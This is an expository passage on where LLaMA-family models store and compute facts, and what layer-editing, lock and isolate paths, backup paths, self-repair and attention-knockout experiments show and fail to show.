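Hase and colleagues tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, but later results for LLaMA models are similar. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited LLaMA-2 7B with a variant of ROME. On CounterFact, editing layer 4 for every fact got 99.95% of the new answers' tokens right, compared with 100% when they picked the best layer for each fact. Across five datasets, the best single layer ranged from layer 4 to layer 19. On one of them, randomly chosen layers scored 95.8% and layers selected by their gradient method scored 96.3%.

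The choice of layer mattered more for reworded questions, where random layers scored about 81% and the selected layers scored 90%. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) edited 82 facts in English in LLaMA-3.1 8B and measured how poorly the edits carried over to other languages. It also found large differences between facts. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 facts.

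A successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores something, even when the edit is very narrow. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model finetuned from the first LLaMA. An established method uses linear classifiers to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then shifts their outputs to make answers more truthful. The selected heads worked much better than random ones with this method, but when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. For five of 24 heads chosen at random, editing that head alone matched the effect of finetuning across the whole model.

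The location of an edit does seem to affect whether the old fact survives. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues edited facts about athletes and their sports in Llama-3 8B and two Gemma models. They trained linear classifiers to predict the sport from the models' internal states, and treated the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly as the place where the model looks up the sport. They then finetuned only those layers, and compared this with finetuning the whole model or only the components selected by causal tracing.

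Edits to the lookup layers held up better both when the question changed to multiple choice and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested whether the other half returned. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than finetuning the whole model. Guo and colleagues suggest that tracing favours the components that extract a fact, so an edit there can leave the fact itself in earlier states. Most of their results are averages over the three models, so the evidence for LLaMA alone is less certain.

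These experiments require distinguishing four places in a model. The table uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

| Place | Meaning in this example | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Parameters that link Merkel with German | Change parameters and test whether the old answer survives in other formats |
| Computed | Layers that turn "Angela Merkel" into a state the model can use to answer | Skip layers at these two words |
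| Read | Layers where later positions copy from "Angela Merkel" | Block attention to these two words |
| Editable | Parameters whose change produces a different answer | Edit each layer in turn |

### The layers a subject must pass through

Hochman and colleagues studied the second of these places in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact facts for each model. They included only facts that the model completed correctly with a single token. They looked for the layers that the subject tokens must pass through before the model can answer.

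Their first operation, called lock, finds where this processing can stop. It takes the subject's state after layer l and copies it into every later layer at the same positions:

x(l + k) ← x(l) for every k > 0

The model processes the other positions as usual. If a researcher locks "Angela Merkel" at a very early layer, the model may continue with a word such as "The". In the paper's example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the subject can be locked and the model still answers "German".

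The second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt with a subject of the same type and token length but a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". To test a path through layers 4 and 8, it works as follows:

1. Run the Gates prompt and save the states at "Bill Gates".
2. Run the Merkel prompt, but feed the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly into layer 4.
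3. Feed the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8.
4. Insert the saved Gates states at the subject positions in the skipped layers, so that later tokens can read only information about Gates there.

If the model still answers "German" after skipping some layers, it doesn't need those layers for this fact. The search starts from the embeddings and always makes the longest jump that preserves the right answer. For Merkel, a jump to layer 5 produced "English", so the search jumped to layer 4 and from there to layer 8. The search ends when locking the output of the last layer in the path gives the right answer.

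In LLaMA, the subject's state was sufficient from layer 4.61 on average, although some facts needed 15 or 20 layers. The average path had 5.91 steps. In Qwen, both averages were 7.97. The step counts include the embedding, so a typical LLaMA path includes about five of the model's 32 layers. Hardly any path consisted of one layer, which is evidence against the idea that a single layer retrieves a given fact.

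Hochman and colleagues describe the paths as non-contiguous because 33.1% of them in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen skip at least one layer. This description suits Qwen better, since two-thirds of LLaMA's paths skip no layers and the average across all its paths is only 0.7 skipped layers. For most facts, LLaMA seems to need all of its first few layers.

The lock test is also lenient, because it only requires "German" to remain the most likely token. That token's probability could fall from 90% to 30% without affecting the result. Some answers may need little processing because the model can guess them from surface cues, such as the German-sounding name "Merkel". Saynova and colleagues found such cues in many CounterFact prompts. Repeating the search on their exact recall prompts would show whether recalled facts need more layers.

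### What the final state can do alone

Hochman and colleagues ran four further tests to find out what the state at the end of a path contributes. The table shows how often the model failed to give the correct answer.

| Change at the subject positions | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the path, then replace the final state with the other subject's state | 99.50% | 99.40% |
| Use the final state in later layers and the other subject's states in all earlier ones | 44.50% | 56.05% |
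| Use the final state in the path's layers and all later ones, and the other subject's states in skipped layers | 34.45% | 53.20% |
| Use the final state in every layer | 37.00% | 62.65% |

Replacing the final state breaks almost every answer, so the model still depends on the subject positions after the path ends. But supplying the final state alone fails in 44.50% of LLaMA cases, even though locking that same state succeeds in all of them by definition. The two interventions differ only in the earlier layers, which contain Merkel's states in one and Gates's in the other.

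Hochman and colleagues conclude that later tokens also use earlier forms of the subject. The Gates states could also cause failures by actively promoting "English", but this cannot explain every failure, because the last test contains no information about Gates and still fails in 37.00% of cases. However, that test puts a state from around layer 5 into the first layer, which never receives such a state in a normal run.

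A separate test shows more directly that some layers have to pass information to later tokens. For each layer in a path, the researchers kept the layer's correct output at the subject but gave later tokens access only to the other subject's state as the layer's input. In LLaMA, 50.1% of paths needed at least one layer where later tokens had access to the correct subject's state. These paths averaged 7.4 steps, compared with 4.4 for the rest.

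About 15% of paths in both models needed this as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues had not expected it, because the model is unlikely to have found the mother tongue by then. Later tokens may copy the name itself, and the model may then do part of the recall at those positions.

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the subject's state must represent Angela Merkel as a recognisable person before the model can answer. Patchscopes, the decoding method that Biran and colleagues used for two-hop questions, recovered the full name for only 12.9% of the paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. They conclude that the model often retrieves a fact without first forming an explicit entity state.

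This conclusion depends heavily on the decoding method. Reconstructing a full name from its last token may take more processing than answering one question about the person. In the two-hop experiments on LLaMA-3 8B, the bridge entity first became decodable around layer 9 on average, well after most of these paths have ended. The state at layer 4 may therefore distinguish Merkel from other people even if her name can't be decoded from it.

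### Backup paths

In a second search, Hochman and colleagues let the path continue beyond the layer where the subject's state first becomes sufficient. This search found a different path for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. In LLaMA, these alternative paths averaged 9.47 steps and ended around layer 14. For 35.4% of LLaMA prompts, the early part of one path could be joined to the late part of the other.

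If several sets of layers can produce the same answer, no single set can be called the location of the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest this also explains the editing results, because an edit could succeed at any stage the subject has to pass through. They did not edit any facts, so they have not tested this explanation.

Their greedy search takes the longest jump at each step without checking every combination of layers. It can miss other paths, so they regard their figures as a lower limit on redundancy. The rule also favours late layers whenever they are sufficient. When they removed the conflicting information about Gates from the skipped layers, the alternative paths in LLaMA kept a similar length but ended around layer 18 instead of 14. The number of steps therefore seems more reliable than their exact position.

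It is also unclear whether a model uses these backup paths in a normal run. The experiment feeds an unprocessed name into a middle layer, which does not normally happen. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers' ability to process it could be a leftover from training. To test for an active backup, a researcher could disable the primary path's layers at the subject, without feeding the name in again, and see whether later layers compensate.

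### Self-repair after a component is removed

Models sometimes make up for a removed component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output from other prompts. They compared the resulting change in the top token's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit.

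For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. The drop should have been at least as large as that contribution, because later layers also lose an input. When an attention layer was removed, another attention layer a little higher up often raised the logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the most likely token, pushed it down less. Around the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

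McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model whose output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, and x normally equals u. Suppose that f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. With an input of 3, x supplies the whole output of 3. If a researcher sets x to 0, f becomes 3 and the output stays the same, so the removal does not reveal x's contribution to the normal run.

The term "self-repair" suggests that a spare part switches on when another fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers a different explanation, based on true-or-false questions in Llama-3 8B Instruct and three other models. In the LLaMA model, one neuron in layer 18 accounted for 52.7% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal λ in this neuron, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. Within this range, the contribution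 of many later components followed a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

If b is 0.1 and γ is −0.3, the later component contributes −0.2 in a normal run and 0.1 when the signal is removed. The component follows the same rule in both runs, even though the increase of 0.3 makes it appear to compensate for the missing signal. Across the four models, 52 of the 68 components with a reliable slope had a negative one. This proportion may not apply to other components, because the researchers chose ones associated with words for truth and falsehood. They also studied only this one task.

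In many LLaMA-family models, layers also oppose one another without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Four of the six other model families showed the same pattern, but GPT-2 did not. The next layer may therefore cancel part of what a LLaMA layer contributes, and removing the earlier layer would also remove the need for that correction.

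More than one process can compensate for a removed component at once. In the smaller model Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) successively removed ten attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Heads that normally suppress the answer gradually stopped doing so, while backup heads contributed more. Rushing and Nanda had already found that the rescaling before the final logits compensates for some losses without any particular component responding.

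The model may therefore use a component even if removing it has little effect, just as leakage can hide a connection's importance in an attention knockout. But Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so removal can often still identify the most important ones.

Removing components together can reveal effects that don't appear when each is removed alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which help the model choose the right name in a sentence. It ranked heads first by the effect of removing each one alone, and then by how much that effect grew when the three main heads were also removed. The first ranking separated the backup heads from other heads only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60, while the second reached 0.94.

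### Early states and late reading

The subject's average layer of 4.61 seems to conflict with the attention knockout results. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, Lu and colleagues found the largest losses when they blocked the answer position from attending to the subject in layers 10 to 20.

The two results are compatible because locking a state does not block attention to it. When a researcher locks "Angela Merkel" at layer 9, heads in layer 20 can still read from those two positions, but they get the layer 9 state instead of a more processed one. Locking shows when the subject's state is ready for use, while a knockout shows when other positions use it. Replacing the final state breaks 99.50% of answers, which also indicates that other positions read important information from the subject after its state is ready. That test may overstate the dependence, since it supplies a wrong subject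 as well as removing the right one.

A delay between the two is plausible because the answer position needs information from "mother tongue" before it can select the right information about Merkel. The paths that depend on layer 0 show that some reading also happens earlier.

However, a sufficient state need not contain the word "German". Hochman and colleagues say that the attribute is fully available at the end of the path, but lock leaves all the MLP layers at "is" running. Yan and Jia's results for LLaMA-3 8B suggest that these layers could retrieve Merkel's mother tongue from a state that only identifies her. If so, the path would show how long the model takes to recognise the subject in a usable way, and some of the stored fact would lie in layers outside the path.

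Most of these prompts put the relation before the subject, so the state at "Merkel" can already include "mother tongue" and the model can look up the specific answer there. The causal mask prevents this in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", where the relation comes after the subject. Hochman and colleagues found no strong general effect of word order, but few of their prompts put the subject first.

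Combining the methods would separate these cases. A researcher could lock the subject as soon as its state is sufficient, then block "is" from attending to it in different layers to find where information moves from the subject to "is". Disabling the MLP layers at "is" after that point would show whether that information already contained the answer. As a control, the researcher would also have to disable the same MLP layers on a prompt that states Merkel's mother tongue outright, because the model may need them to produce any answer.
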